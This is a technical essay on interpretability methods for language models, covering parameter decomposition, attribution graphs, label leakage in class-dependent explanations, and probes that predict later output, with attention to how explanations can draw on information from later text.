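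*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a small four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. One part of the model responds to the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in a smiley, and hardly at all to colons elsewhere. The researchers edited the model directly, without an explainer, by replacing that part's $U$ with the direction for the letter "o". The model then began to complete emoticons as surprised faces. They had picked an easy case, and ordinary fine-tuning on 947 examples made the same change with fewer side effects.

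A matrix can be split into a sum of parts in countless ways. The method looks for a split in which the model needs as few parts as possible to process each token, so it has to measure how much each part is needed at each token.

### The score and the masks it permits

In *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) define a part's importance on an input as the extent to which removing it would change the model's output. They call this score "causal importance", using "causal" in the cause-and-effect sense.

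Let $g_c$, between 0 and 1, be the score of part $c$ at one token. The score sets a floor on how far an experimenter may turn the part down:

$$m_c = g_c + (1 - g_c)\,r_c, \quad 0 \le r_c \le 1, \qquad W' = \sum_c m_c\, U_c V_c^\top.$$

The multiplier $m_c$ is called a mask. With a score of 1, the mask must be 1, which leaves the part intact. With a score of 0.4, the mask can be anything from 0.4 to 1, and with a score of 0, it can be anything from 0, which removes the part completely, to 1. The scores are correct if the model gives nearly the same output with $W'$ in place of $W$ for every choice of the $r_c$.

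The words "every choice" make this a strict test. If one part raises the score of the next word "loan" by 3 and another lowers it by 3, removing both leaves that score unchanged, so a method that only removed them together could rate both as unimportant. Here an experimenter may also remove just one, which shifts the score of "loan" by 3, so both parts must have high importance scores.

A second network, the scorer, learns to predict the scores, because trying every combination of masks would take far too many runs. The scorer and the parts are trained together to make the masked model reproduce the original model's output while keeping the scores low. If training didn't favor low scores, the scorer could give every part a 1.

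### How the scorer came to read the whole text

The first of these methods, Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition (APD), estimated each part's importance from gradients of the model's output instead of using a scorer, so its explanations directly used the finished output. It then kept a fixed number of the top-ranked parts, and the user had to guess that number in advance. Each part was as large as the entire model.

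The 2025 method, SPD, scored each part with its own tiny network, whose only input was the number $V_c^\top a$. In a language model, that number would come from one matrix at one token, so the score would be causally ordered. The training signal still comes from the final output, as with a probe trained on hindsight labels. Bushnaq and colleagues tested SPD on toy networks and expected other models to need more expressive scorers.

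Christensen and Smith (2025), in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, explained why a scorer for text needs to read other tokens. In their example, "Sat by the river bank, the bank manager", the second "bank" is probably more important than the first by the time the model reaches "manager". But the two activations can be the same before the model has mixed in any context, and a scorer that reads only the local activation then has to give both the same score. The problem is worst for value vectors, because attention can give two identical value vectors very different weights. So Christensen and Smith put a small attention network in front of the scorer to give it information from other tokens.

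This shows that the scorer must compare tokens, but some comparisons only require looking back. A scorer can detect the repetition at the second "bank" from the prefix alone, but it could mark down the first "bank" for being repeated later only if it read ahead. Christensen and Smith's scorer appears to read ahead, because their published algorithm has no mask to block later tokens, and its table of relative positions has twice as many rows as the text has tokens, enough for distances in both directions.

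They tested it on a two-layer model with a simple copying task. A marker token appears at a random place and again at the end, and the model has to repeat whatever followed the first marker. In the first layer's value matrix, the scorer found one necessary part at the first marker and none at the last. The matrix receives the same vector at both, because this model adds position information only to queries and keys, so a scorer that read only the current token could not have told them apart. A scorer that read only the current and earlier tokens could have, because only the last marker has another marker before it. The result therefore supports letting the scorer read other tokens, but not necessarily later ones. For an experiment on GPT-2 small, Christensen and Smith used a scorer with no attention at all.

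The 2026 method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), removed the remaining limits. It decomposed all 24 attention and MLP matrices of the 67-million-parameter model. Its scorer is an eight-layer transformer that, at each token, takes in the inputs to all 24 matrices, 27,648 numbers in total, and returns 38,912 scores. The paper's settings list the scorer's attention as "Bidirectional (no causal mask)", so it reads later tokens as well as later layers. A score for a first-layer part at "bank" can depend on the last layer's activation at "manager".

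The scorer is also large. The dimensions in the appendix imply that it has about 540 million weights, eight times as many as the model it explains. Given a text, a network of that size could infer a good deal that the model never computes.

*Weights Read and Write Features* (2026), which applies parameter decomposition to Google's Gemma-2-2B, gives a practical reason for widening the scorer's input. When the scorer received only the vector entering a weight, most parts could end up "near-dead", active on only a handful of unrelated tokens. To avoid this, the paper trains the scorer on the residual stream instead.

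### Why a correct score can depend on later text

Suppose one part of a value matrix only carries the financial sense of "bank" forward to later tokens. Removing it at "bank" would change later predictions in "The bank manager", which use that sense, but not in "The bank was muddy", if predictions there use only the river sense. The part's correct score at "bank" is therefore 1 in the first text and 0 in the second, even though the model's state at "bank" is identical in both.

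A scorer restricted to the causal past must give the part the same score in both texts. A score that is too low lets the masks damage the output, while one that is too high adds only a small penalty, so the scorer would probably keep the part switched on in both. Its list of important parts would be safe but longer than necessary. A scorer that reads ahead can drop the part when the text goes on to mention mud, which better answers the question of which parts the model needed to process this passage.

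The score is a poor guide to what the model had concluded at "bank". VPD's training compares outputs at every token of a passage, so a part can get a high score because of the next prediction or one forty tokens later. The financial part could be weaker than a river part beside it and still score 1 because "manager" came next.

For claims about the state itself, Bushnaq and colleagues provide a second measure, the subcomponent activation:

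$$a_c = \|U_c\|\, V_c^\top \varphi,$$

where $\varphi$ is the vector entering the matrix. It measures how strongly the part responded and uses nothing from later layers or tokens. The two measures can disagree. A part may respond strongly and still get a low score, because later layers suppress its effect.

In one of the paper's examples, the activations and scores agree. The text is "I'd like to do something like this", and the part responds mainly to verbs. Its activation is 12.7 on "do" and 19.1 on the first "like", and both have a score of 1. On the second "like", which is not a verb, the activation is 2.9 and the score is 0. The activations are good evidence that the model had distinguished the two uses of "like" by that layer. The scores alone would be weaker evidence, because the scorer could have worked out the difference from the rest of the sentence.

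To apply the suffix test to these scores, a researcher should ask for scores that concern only the model's prediction at one token, such as "bank", and then change the text after it. That prediction depends only on the prefix, so whether it needed a given part can't depend on the suffix. If the scores change, the scorer is wrong about at least one of the texts. Scores that also cover later predictions could change and still be right, because the new suffix may make a part more or less important to those predictions.

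### Closing a bracket

VPD can produce scores for a single prediction, and the clearest example uses the text `<u,v>`. After "v", the model gives the closing bracket `>` a probability of 0.547. To find the parts responsible, Bushnaq and colleagues started with the scorer's output for the prompt and discarded every part with a score of zero. They then adjusted the remaining scores for this prompt alone, lowering them as far as possible while keeping `>` likely. They call this pruning and did it in two ways.

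In the simpler version, each mask equals its score, so a part with a score of 0 disappears. This left 14 parts. In the adversarial version, the masks vary at random within the permitted range, and an optimiser also searches that range for the masks that do the most damage. This left 158 parts. The 14 parts predicted `>` correctly under their own masks but failed completely under adversarial ones.

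The two sizes are not a controlled comparison, because the simpler version also used a penalty on high scores that was twice as heavy. The failure under adversarial masks is better evidence that the short list is incomplete, and an ablation supports it. The researchers removed the parts that carry the output of the second layer's attention to "v":

| Where they removed the parts | Probability of `>` after removal |
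|---|---|
| Original model | 0.015 |
| 158-part explanation, adversarial masks | 0.021 |
| 158-part explanation, masks equal to scores | about 1.000 |

The original model clearly depends on this step. Under the simpler masks, the explanation gets the right answer without it.

The likely reason is that the simpler masks can themselves help select the answer. The pruning rewards a high probability for `>`, and a mask can raise that probability by deleting the parts that favour a comma or a round bracket. The mask then contains information about the answer, which the procedure was given at the start. Explanations pruned in this way often predict the chosen token more confidently than the model does, which is a warning sign. Adversarial masks make it harder to raise the probability by deletion, because the optimiser can switch the competing parts back on.

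The same pattern appears in "The princess lost her crown", where the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 after "lost". Simple pruning left six parts, which raised this to 0.895 under their own masks, but adversarial masks reduced it to less than 0.0005. Adversarial pruning left 150 parts, with a probability of 0.443 under adversarial masks, so even the longer list was incomplete. The researchers also pruned for "his" in the same sentence about a prince, and again got six parts. When they ran the princess sentence with only those six, the model predicted "his". They suggest that male pronouns may be the model's default. The result shows that a short list can reproduce the answer it was fitted to even when a different one fits the text.

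Adversarial masks do not remove every source of later information. The researchers chose `>` as the target because it is the correct next token, and the initial scores come from a scorer that reads the whole prompt, including the answer if the prompt contains the final `>`. A researcher could easily run the adjusted suffix test here by deleting the final `>` and pruning again for the same prediction after "v". The model's states up to "v" would be identical, so the list should stay the same apart from variation between runs.

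The model's predictions at earlier tokens help show when it worked out that a bracket needed closing, which neither list does. After "u", its top choice was already `>`, at 0.119. It did not predict a closing bracket after the comma, but after "v" it predicted one with much more confidence than after "u". Adversarial pruning left 162 parts for the prediction after "u", slightly more than for the one after "v", despite a heavier penalty, so the number of parts does not indicate how close the model was to a conclusion.

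Removing parts of the original model gives further evidence that does not depend on the scores being right. Two MLP parts had the largest direct influence on `>`. Removing one lowered the probability of `>` to 0.158, removing the other lowered it to 0.243, and removing both lowered it to 0.046. The model then favoured other delimiters, such as a round closing bracket. So these two parts seem to supply the type of bracket, while other parts of the model seem to represent that something is still open.

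### How far the scores can be trusted

If the scores were perfect, no permitted set of masks would change the model's output much. Bushnaq and colleagues tested this by letting an optimiser search for harmful masks for increasing numbers of steps. They measured the damage as KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of predictions are identical and grows as they differ more.

| Steps of attack | KL divergence from the original model |
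|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

For comparison, setting all of the model's weight matrices to zero gives about 67. The decomposition holds up reasonably well under a short attack, but a long attack can ruin the model's predictions using only masks that the scores permit.

Perfect robustness may be an unreasonable requirement. If 1,000 idle parts each add 0.01 or −0.01 to some quantity at random, their sum will typically be about ±0.3, which the model can tolerate. But an attacker who removes only the negative ones leaves a sum of about 5. To limit this, the researchers made the attacker use the same choices for all 128 passages in a batch, so that it could not exploit the noise in one passage. The high figures at 160 and 320 steps therefore probably reflect real faults in the decomposition as well as noise. The researchers think much better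 robustness is achievable, but say they have no fully satisfying answer to how much is enough. They suggest requiring robustness against the removals that someone would realistically make.

Average performance is better than the worst case but far from perfect. Of roughly 10,000 parts in use across the model, about 205 have a score above zero at a typical token. With random masks, the model's prediction loss rises from 2.71 to 2.84, about the same loss the original model had after 27% of its training compute. With masks equal to the scores, the loss rises to 2.99, about what the original model had after 9%.

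A score of 0 is therefore a prediction that removing the part would do no harm, and the prediction is sometimes wrong. To check it for a particular part, a researcher can remove that part from the original model at that token and compare the outputs, which takes one extra run. If several parts compensate for each other, removing any one of them alone would do no harm, so the researcher should also remove parts in combination.

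To find out how much the scores depend on later information, a researcher could train a second scorer in the same way, but block its attention to later tokens and give it only the layers up to the part being scored. If its lists were just as short and robust, the later information would have been unnecessary. If its lists were longer, the extra parts would be those that might have mattered at that token but did not, given the text that followed.

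## Attributions traced back from a chosen answer

Researchers explained the closing bracket by picking the output first and then searching for the weights behind it. Attribution methods also start from a chosen output, then score each input word or feature inside the model by how much it contributed to that output. Choosing the output first can bring in information the model did not yet have, even if every step of the calculation follows the model's own order.

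### From an output back to its inputs

There are several ways to compute such scores. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, lists methods that delete words and watch the output, methods that fit a simple model around one input, and methods that use gradients. The plainest gradient method multiplies each input by its gradient:

$$A_i = x_i \cdot \frac{\partial s_k}{\partial x_i}.$$

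Here $s_k$ is the model's score for the chosen output $k$, before the model turns its scores into probabilities. The derivative measures how fast that score rises with input $x_i$. For a word, the method sums the products over all the numbers in the word's vector. The same formula works for an activation or a feature in the middle of the model.

The state at "bank" with equal financial and river components shows what the choice of $k$ does. Let both components have the value 1, and suppose the rest of the model computes

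$$s_{\text{loan}} = 2f + 0.1r, \qquad s_{\text{fishing}} = 0.1f + 2r,$$

where $f$ is the financial component and $r$ the river component.

| Chosen output | Score of finance | Score of river | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| "loan" | 2.0 | 0.1 | 2.1 |
| "fishing" | 0.1 | 2.0 | 2.1 |
| "loan" minus "fishing" | 1.9 | −1.9 | 0 |

All three rows correctly describe the same state, but someone who sees only the first will think the model favoured the financial meaning at "bank". The last row compares the two outputs, and its total of zero shows that the state favoured neither.

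Gradient times input is exact here because the example is linear. In a real network, the gradient describes only the effect of very small changes to the input, and it can be close to zero for the word that made the model certain. Integrated gradients, a common refinement, averages the gradient along a path from a neutral baseline to the real input, so that the scores add up to the total change in $s_k$ between the two. This makes the calculation more reliable, but the researcher still has to choose $k$.

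### Highlights that give away the answer

Many explanations highlight only the highest-scoring inputs. The selection of inputs can then reveal the answer, even if the inputs themselves provide no evidence for it.

Suppose a model reads reviews and answers "yes" or "no" to the question of whether the writer liked the film. Every review happens to contain the words "Tuesday" and "window", which have nothing to do with the answer, and half the answers are "yes". An explainer looks up the model's answer and highlights "Tuesday" for "yes" and "window" for "no". Then

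$$P(\text{yes} \mid \text{the review contains "Tuesday"}) = 0.5,$$
$$P(\text{yes} \mid \text{the explainer highlighted "Tuesday"}) = 1.$$

Anyone who learns the code can predict the model's answers perfectly from the highlights, so a test that measures only how well highlights predict answers would give this explainer a perfect score. If the two words come early in the review, the highlight also seems to show that the model had settled on its answer by then. The suffix test exposes this false impression, because changing the end of the review to flip the answer moves the highlight from one word to the other, although the model's states at both words stay the same.

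Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, give a medical example in which an explainer selects the patient's height when the answer is pneumonia and hair colour when it is a cold. They also define the problem formally. Let $x_v$ be the values of the selected inputs, $y$ the answer, and $E_v$ a variable that is 1 if the explainer selected exactly the set $v$. An explanation is *encoding* if, for some selections that occur, $y$ still depends on $E_v$ once $x_v$ is known. In the film example, $x_v$ is the word "Tuesday", which leaves the probability at one half, but knowing that the explainer selected it determines the answer. *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage* (2024) defines label leakage in nearly the same way, and adds a second kind of leakage, in which the selection reveals the values of inputs that it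 leaves out.

Such a code can arise unintentionally. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) studies explainers in which a selector network picks pixels and a predictor network predicts the answer from those pixels alone. Training the two networks together can produce a code between them. One such method, L2X, selected a single pixel from each picture of a handwritten digit, and its predictor identified the digit with 96.0% accuracy. A single pixel contains little information about a digit, but the selector had identified the digit from the whole picture and encoded the result in the pixel's position.

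A milder form leaves out an input that determines which other inputs matter, which Puli and colleagues call control flow. They gave Llama 3 reviews such as "My day was resplendent and the movie was hollow", followed by either "that is it" or "oh wait, reverse the adjectives". The model had to judge the sentiment about the film and select all the words it had relied on. It selected "hollow" with the first ending and "resplendent" with the second. In more than 70% of cases, it selected the adjective that applied to the film but omitted the sentence that determined which adjective that was. Because that sentence comes last, the highlight on an early word depended on text the model had not yet read when it processed the word, and the explanation did not show this dependence.

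### True answers and predicted answers

The explainer may start from the answer the model gave or from the answer that turned out to be true. *Don't be fooled* (Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath, 2023) shows that this choice matters. It calls a method class-dependent if its scores change with the class it is asked to explain, as in the table above. Most popular methods, including SHAP, LIME and integrated gradients, are class-dependent.

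Given the true answer, a class-dependent method can produce a highlight that predicts the answer *better* than the complete input does. In their illustration, a patient's discharge notes imply a 55% chance of returning to hospital. If the highlight drops the word "denies" from "denies chest pain", the chance appears to be 80%. Suppose another selection from the same notes makes it look 75% likely that the patient will stay out of hospital. An explainer that knows what happened can show whichever selection fits. The average log-probability of the true outcome is then

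$$0.55 \ln 0.80 + 0.45 \ln 0.75 \approx -0.25,$$

compared with $0.55 \ln 0.55 + 0.45 \ln 0.45 \approx -0.69$ for the complete notes. No selection made from the notes alone could do that on average, so the improvement must come from the outcome. Jethani and colleagues call this label leakage.

An explainer that starts from the model's own prediction has no access to the outcome, so it cannot leak it. It would show the 80% selection every time, and its average log score would be $0.55 \ln 0.80 + 0.45 \ln 0.20 \approx -0.85$, worse than that of the complete notes. It makes a model that was at 55% look as if it had been at 80%. Most attributions for language models start from a token the model produced, so they are more likely to overstate the model's confidence than to leak the outcome.

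On three clinical datasets (heart recordings, retinal photographs and discharge notes), Jethani and colleagues found that highlights made with the true answer often led to better predictions than the complete input. An imperfect evaluation model could also cause this. But the improvement was smaller for methods that provably cannot leak, which suggests that leakage caused most of it.

### Remedies, and what they miss

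*Don't be fooled* proposes explaining the model's whole distribution over answers instead of a single class. The SHAP-KL method rates a set of inputs by how closely the model's distribution given only that set matches its distribution given all the inputs. For the patient at 55%, a selection that raises the figure to 80% therefore scores badly. In practice, the advantage was small once the older methods explained the predicted class. Methods that use the whole distribution scored higher on average on two of the datasets and lower on the discharge notes.

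The 2021 paper instead keeps the predicting network from learning the code. Its test, EVAL-X, trains a separate network to predict the answer from randomly chosen inputs. This network is never trained on the explainer's selections, so it can't learn what they stand for. Under EVAL-X, L2X's accuracy on digits fell from 96.0% to 11.4%, about the level of guessing. Jethani and colleagues then built an explainer, REAL-X, whose predictor also learns from random selections. Its accuracy fell only from 93.8% to 86.7%. When two radiologists ranked the explanations of four methods on 50 chest X-rays, REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, and the next best method had 2.29.

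Three years later Puli and colleagues showed that this remedy fails too when the explanation has to be very short. They made pictures of four patches, in which a colour on the left determined whether the upper or the lower animal on the right supplied the label, "dog" or "cat". REAL-X, allowed one patch, always showed the animal that counted and never the colour. EVAL-X gave that kind of explanation −0.41, better than the −0.61 it gave to an honest explainer that always shows the same patch. Their own score, STRIPE-X, subtracts a penalty for whatever the selection adds:

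$$\text{STRIPE-X} = \text{EVAL-X} - \alpha\, \mathbb{E}\big[ I(E_v ; y \mid x_v) \big].$$

$I$ is mutual information, which is zero if $E_v$ adds no information about $y$. The experiments set $\alpha = 20$. The score of the explanation that hides the colour drops to −0.87, while the honest one stays at −0.61. The "Tuesday" explainer would score $-0.69 - 20 \times 0.69 \approx -14.6$.

These scores depend on trained networks, which may estimate the probabilities badly. They also measure whether a highlight shows the text it depends on, so a highlight that draws on later text can pass if it includes that text. If Llama 3 had selected "reverse the adjectives" along with "resplendent", the explanation would have shown what it depended on. It would then be a fair account of the answer, but not of the model's state at "resplendent".

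### Attribution graphs

An attribution graph applies the same idea to the steps inside a model. Ameisen and colleagues build one for a single prompt and a chosen output token. Besides that output, the graph has nodes for the tokens of the prompt, for the active features of a cross-layer transcoder (which stands in for the model's MLPs), and for errors, meaning whatever part of the MLP outputs the transcoder failed to reproduce. The edge from a source $s$ to a target $t$ has the weight

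$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t},$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of the source and $w_{s \to t}$ is the rate at which it raises the input of the target. This is gradient times input again, one step at a time.

The edges add up exactly only if everything between two features is linear, so the researchers freeze the attention patterns and the factors that rescale the residual stream at their values on that prompt. The graph can then show what information attention moved from one token to another, but not why the attention patterns had those values.

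In one example, the prompt ends "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", and the model completes it with "DAG". The graph has paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" through features that promote the letters D, A and G. "National" hardly appears, perhaps because it acts mainly by influencing attention.

The complete graph can have millions of edges, so the researchers prune it. They take the absolute values of the edges into each node, scale them to sum to one, and call the resulting matrix $A$. The total influence of one node on another over paths of every length is

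$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I - A)^{-1} - I.$$

They keep the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence on the output, which typically removes nine nodes in ten. For another acronym, the default setting left 55 nodes and a completeness score of 0.70. Completeness measures how much of the input to the important nodes comes from something other than errors. A looser setting left 236 nodes and a score of 0.87.

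The chosen output affects the graph most during pruning. In the "bank" example, finance has $2.0/2.1$, or 95%, of the influence on "loan", so a pruned graph for "loan" could lose the river component. The procedure can avoid this by accepting several output tokens at once and weighting them by probability. If "loan" and "fishing" were equally likely, each component would have half the influence and both would stay. Because the method uses absolute values, it can also keep features that work against the output, which the highlights for the hospital patient would not have shown.

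### How well the graphs match the model

The largest replacement model for the 18-layer network, run on its own, chose the same most likely next token as the original in 50% of cases. The test used only prompts where the original was right but less than 80% confident. Zhuo and colleagues also kept only prompts that the model completed correctly. In their graphs for Qwen3-8B-Base, about 62% of the influence from the prompt to the output passed through no error node. Figures like these are little evidence of how well the graphs explain a model's mistakes, which investigators often want to understand.

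Adding the errors back in guarantees that the replacement matches the model exactly on a single prompt, so the match is no evidence that the two work in the same way. To test whether they do, Ameisen and colleagues changed features in both and compared the effects. One layer after a change, the effects pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction), but the differences grew over further layers. Over 20 prompts, the influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of ablating the first. The graphs are therefore a good source of hypotheses, but those hypotheses still need to be tested.

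Two other results show that an attribution score can differ greatly from a causal effect. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), researchers added a concept to a model's activations and asked whether the model detected one. Ablating the 200 features that most directly promoted the answer "Yes" made no measurable difference to how often it detected one. The features that mattered had negative scores, so an analyst who traced back from "Yes" and kept only the highest-scoring features would have missed them. Ablating fewer than 200 of these negative-scoring features reduced detection from 39.5% to 10.1%.

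Ablating features one at a time is also an imperfect way to judge attributions. Using cross-layer transcoders for two small models, *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate* (2026) found that most single ablations changed nothing because other features compensated. On average, only 185 features in Gemma-2-2B and 255 in Llama-3.2-1B had any effect, so ablation ranked the remaining features randomly. Gradient-based rankings did better for those remaining features. Removing features in combination, as adversarial masks do with weights, accounts for some of this redundancy.

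### What the forward order prevents

Every edge in an attribution graph runs from a lower layer to a higher one, at the same token or a later one, so the graph avoids the acausal crosscoder's fault of using later layers to explain earlier ones.

This order doesn't remove the dependence on the chosen output, because the nodes are still selected using an answer that came later. Frozen attention also leaves gaps in the explanation. When a multiple-choice question asked when the Second World War ended, Claude 3.5 Haiku answered "B", for 1945. The graph traced this answer to features for the token that follows "(B", but omitted the important step of how the model knew that 1945 was right. Errors have no incoming edges, so a trace stops when it reaches one. In one request for malware, written in scrambled capitals, nearly all the nodes over the scrambled words were errors, so the graph didn't show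 where the refusal came from.

Later text can also influence an explanation through the names given to features. While studying addition, Ameisen and colleagues at first took one feature to mean "the sum ends in 5", because of the text that followed where it was active. The feature detected that one number ended in 6 and the other in 9, and the model still had to work out the 5. The feature used only earlier information, but the mistaken name placed the result one step too early. They caught the mistake because they could plot the feature's activity over all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100, which is impossible for a feature like "harmful request".

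An analyst who wants to find out what a model had concluded at "bank" should trace back from the model's prediction at that token, including the likely alternatives. A graph that starts from "loan", forty tokens later, shows what contributed to "loan" instead.

### Time series and the past-only rule

Hospital monitoring makes the order of events hard to ignore. A model that updates a patient's risk every hour must give its 10 o'clock figure without the 11 o'clock readings, and an explanation of the alarm at 10 should do the same. FIT, a method that Tonekaboni and colleagues introduced in *What Went Wrong and When?* (2020), builds this into its score. For a set $S$ of measurements arriving at time $t$, it computes

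$$I(S,t) = \mathrm{KL}\big[p(y \mid X_{1:t}) \,\|\, p(y \mid X_{1:t-1})\big] - \mathrm{KL}\big[p(y \mid X_{1:t}) \,\|\, p(y \mid X_{1:t-1}, x_{S,t})\big].$$

The first KL divergence measures how much all the new readings together changed the prediction, and the second measures how much of that change remains unexplained if only the readings in $S$ are known. A generative model fills in the other new readings using the past and the readings in $S$.

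Suppose the risk was 0.2 before the 10 o'clock readings and 0.6 after them, and that the heart rate alone would have moved it to 0.5. The first term is 0.38 and the second is 0.02, so the heart rate's score is 0.36, which accounts for nearly all of the change. The calculation uses no data from after 10 o'clock. Because the score compares whole predictions, it doesn't require choosing an answer to explain, such as "high risk".

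This strict approach gives almost no credit to a reading that makes no difference now but a great deal two hours later. Dynamask, from Crabbé and van der Schaar (2021), can credit such a reading because it learns a mask over a whole stretch of readings and keeps those needed to preserve the model's outputs. It "removes" a reading by replacing it with an average of readings near it in time, and the user can choose whether that average includes later ones. If the heart rate was 80 at 9 o'clock and 120 at both 10 and 11, a two-sided average replaces the 10 o'clock value with 100, while a past-only average replaces it with 80. The two-sided replacement therefore depends on what happened at 11. The past-only average avoids this, though the mask may still depend on later predictions.

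The same distinction applies to text. A past-only score measures how much each new token changed the model's forecast when it arrived. It would credit "manager" with the shift towards finance and leave the score for "bank" unchanged. A score over the whole passage can credit "bank" with helping the model predict "loan" later, and is better for explaining "loan".

### Diffusion models, where "earlier" means an earlier step

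Diffusion language models begin with masked positions and fill them in over a series of denoising steps, so a word may appear before the words to its left. The causal past of a state therefore covers the whole text as it stood at that step, including words further right, but not words filled in later.

Aswal and Hudelot (2026), in *Temporally-Resolved Token Attribution Reveals the Generation Dynamics of Diffusion Language Models*, adapt integrated gradients to this order. For layer $\ell$ and step $t$ they compute

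$$(a - a') \odot \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F_t}{\partial a}\big(a' + \alpha(a - a')\big)\, d\alpha,$$

where $a$ is the layer's activations with the prompt, $a'$ the activations with the prompt masked, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. $F_t$ is based on the log-probabilities of the target text. By default the target consists of the tokens the model has itself produced by step $t$, which keeps later steps out. The method also accepts a fixed target. If that target is the finished answer, a score at step 3 is about an answer that step 64 completed.

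The masked version keeps the tokens generated so far, which the model chose using the prompt. Some of the prompt's influence therefore remains in the baseline, and the scores may understate that influence at late steps. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) note that masking has an advantage in such models because training has already taught them what a masked position means. Their model, Steerling-8B, fills in the tokens of a block in parallel and goes through the blocks from left to right, so an explanation has to respect the block order as well as the steps.

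In one experiment, Aswal and Hudelot asked a model whether a word had the same sense in two sentences. It said "yes" too often, and one possible reason was that "yes" and "no" drew on the prompt at different depths. The attributions did not support this, since those for both answers centred just above layer 7 of 24. The answers did differ in timing. The model was typically confident of "yes" from the first of its 64 steps, whereas the probability of "no" only just passed 0.5. But this timing is defined with hindsight, because the commitment step is the first step from which the probability of the final answer stays above 0.5. If the probability is 0.6 at step 10, whether step 10 counts depends on the 54 steps after it. The commitment step is therefore a sound description of the whole run, but no monitor could compute it at step 10.

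A second experiment used chains of facts leading to one of two options. The researchers scored each fact by its support for the right option minus its support for the wrong one. When the model answered correctly, the support was concentrated on the facts that led to the answer. For one measure, they reversed the sign when the model answered wrongly, so that a positive score always meant support for the option the model eventually chose. This is suitable for studying what drove the answer, but at an early step it labels facts by an outcome that has not yet happened. *DifFRACT* (2026), which builds pruned attribution graphs for an image generator, takes its 86 targets from various denoising steps, so readers of its graphs also need to consider which step each target comes from.

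### The case for explaining one answer

People who ask for an explanation usually want to know about one answer. A doctor asks why the model suggested pneumonia instead of a cold, and a list of everything the model took into account would be a poor reply. The blog post *Model explanations should be pragmatic, with RSA and RL* makes this precise with Bayes' rule:

$$P(y \mid x, e) = \frac{P(e \mid x, y)}{P(e \mid x)}\, P(y \mid x).$$

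If an explanation $e$ is equally likely whatever the true answer $y$ is, the fraction is 1 and the listener learns nothing new from $e$. A good explanation therefore has to be more likely for some answers than for others.

But the "Tuesday" highlight discriminates perfectly. If the explainer knows the true answer, the fraction for "yes" is $1/0.5 = 2$, the highest possible with two equally likely answers. Discrimination is useful only if it comes from what the highlighted words say, which is the condition in Puli and colleagues' definition.

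Jethani and colleagues, who did most to document the faults of class-dependent methods, also defend them for some purposes. For example, a chemist looking for an antibiotic wants to know which parts of a molecule raise the predicted chance that it stops bacteria. She asks about the same outcome for every molecule, so the choice of outcome can't reveal anything about a particular one. When the class varies from case to case, the researchers advise reading the explanations for all the classes, but admit that this may be too much for people to do. It isn't feasible for a language model with tens of thousands of possible next tokens.

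Contrasting two answers is a workable compromise. Asking "Why 'loan' and not 'fishing'?" gives finance an attribution of 1.9 and river −1.9, so the evidence for both answers stays visible. The analyst should name both answers, and preferably choose them before seeing how the passage ends.

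## Probes that predict what a model will write later

An analyst can trace back from "loan" only after the model has written it. A probe can instead read the activation at an early token and predict what the model will write later. Such a probe depends on later text only for its training labels.

### An early activation with a later label

The simplest version is a linear probe. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, define theirs as

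$$f(h) = \mathrm{softmax}(Wh + b),$$

where $h$ is an activation. The matrix $W$ has one row for each possible answer, and each row measures how far $h$ points in a direction that goes with that answer. The softmax turns these scores into probabilities that sum to one. Training adjusts $W$ and $b$ until the probe gives the correct labels high probabilities, while the language model itself stays fixed.

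To build a probe for later text, a researcher runs the model on many prompts, saves an activation from each, and lets the model continue. The researcher then labels each activation with something about the continuation, such as its eighth token or the animal that appears in a story.

Suppose such a probe reads the state at the end of new prompts and correctly predicts which stories will contain a fox. There are several possible reasons:

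- The model planned. Its state represented a fox as something to write later, and this influenced the words in between.
- The model was using the information for its next word. A state that represents a forest in order to write "trees" also makes a fox more likely further on.
- The probe made the inference. The state represented only what the prompt had mentioned, such as a henhouse, and the probe learned from its labels which animal the model tends to put near henhouses.

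These can all be partly true, and a probe's accuracy alone doesn't distinguish them. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) give the example of a model that writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict many of the model's future tokens, even though counting in twos requires no plan.

### Why greedy decoding helps the probe

In *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs* (2025), Dong, Zhou and colleagues trained probes on the activations a model uses to produce the first token of its response. The probes predicted six attributes of the whole response: its length, the number of reasoning steps, the animal in a story, the option chosen after an explanation, whether that option would be correct, and whether the model's verdict on a statement would match the truth. They beat random guessing on all six, even on prompts from a different dataset. Dong and colleagues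 count this kind of success as planning by definition.

Their labels came from greedy decoding, in which the model always writes its most probable next token. The response is then a fixed function of the prompt. If $x$ is the prompt, $F(x)$ the activation, $G(x)$ the response and $g$ the rule that extracts the attribute, the probe has to learn the mapping

$$F(x) \longmapsto g(G(x)).$$

The activation and the label both depend only on the prompt $x$. As long as prompts with different labels have different activations, some function maps every activation to the right label, whether or not the model has already chosen what to write. A sufficiently powerful probe could learn that function from enough examples.

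Greedy decoding also makes the model look more certain than it is. Suppose the model is about to name the animal in a story, and gives "fox" a probability of 0.51 and "owl" 0.49. If the model samples its words, the label is "fox" in 51% of continuations, so the best forecast for "fox" is 0.51. With greedy decoding the label is "fox" every time, so a probe that outputs 1.0 for "fox" is always right, even though the model was almost evenly split.

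Dong and colleagues mention this limitation and suggest averaging the label over about ten sampled responses, or training the probe to predict the whole distribution. Either change would correct the overconfidence, but it would not show whether the model or the probe had made the inference.

The same doubt applies to another finding by Dong and colleagues. When they asked models to estimate the length of their own responses, the estimates were much worse than the probe's. Dong and colleagues conclude that the models hold planning information they cannot explicitly access. But the probe had also trained on many examples of the model's response lengths, while the model had at most a few in its prompt.

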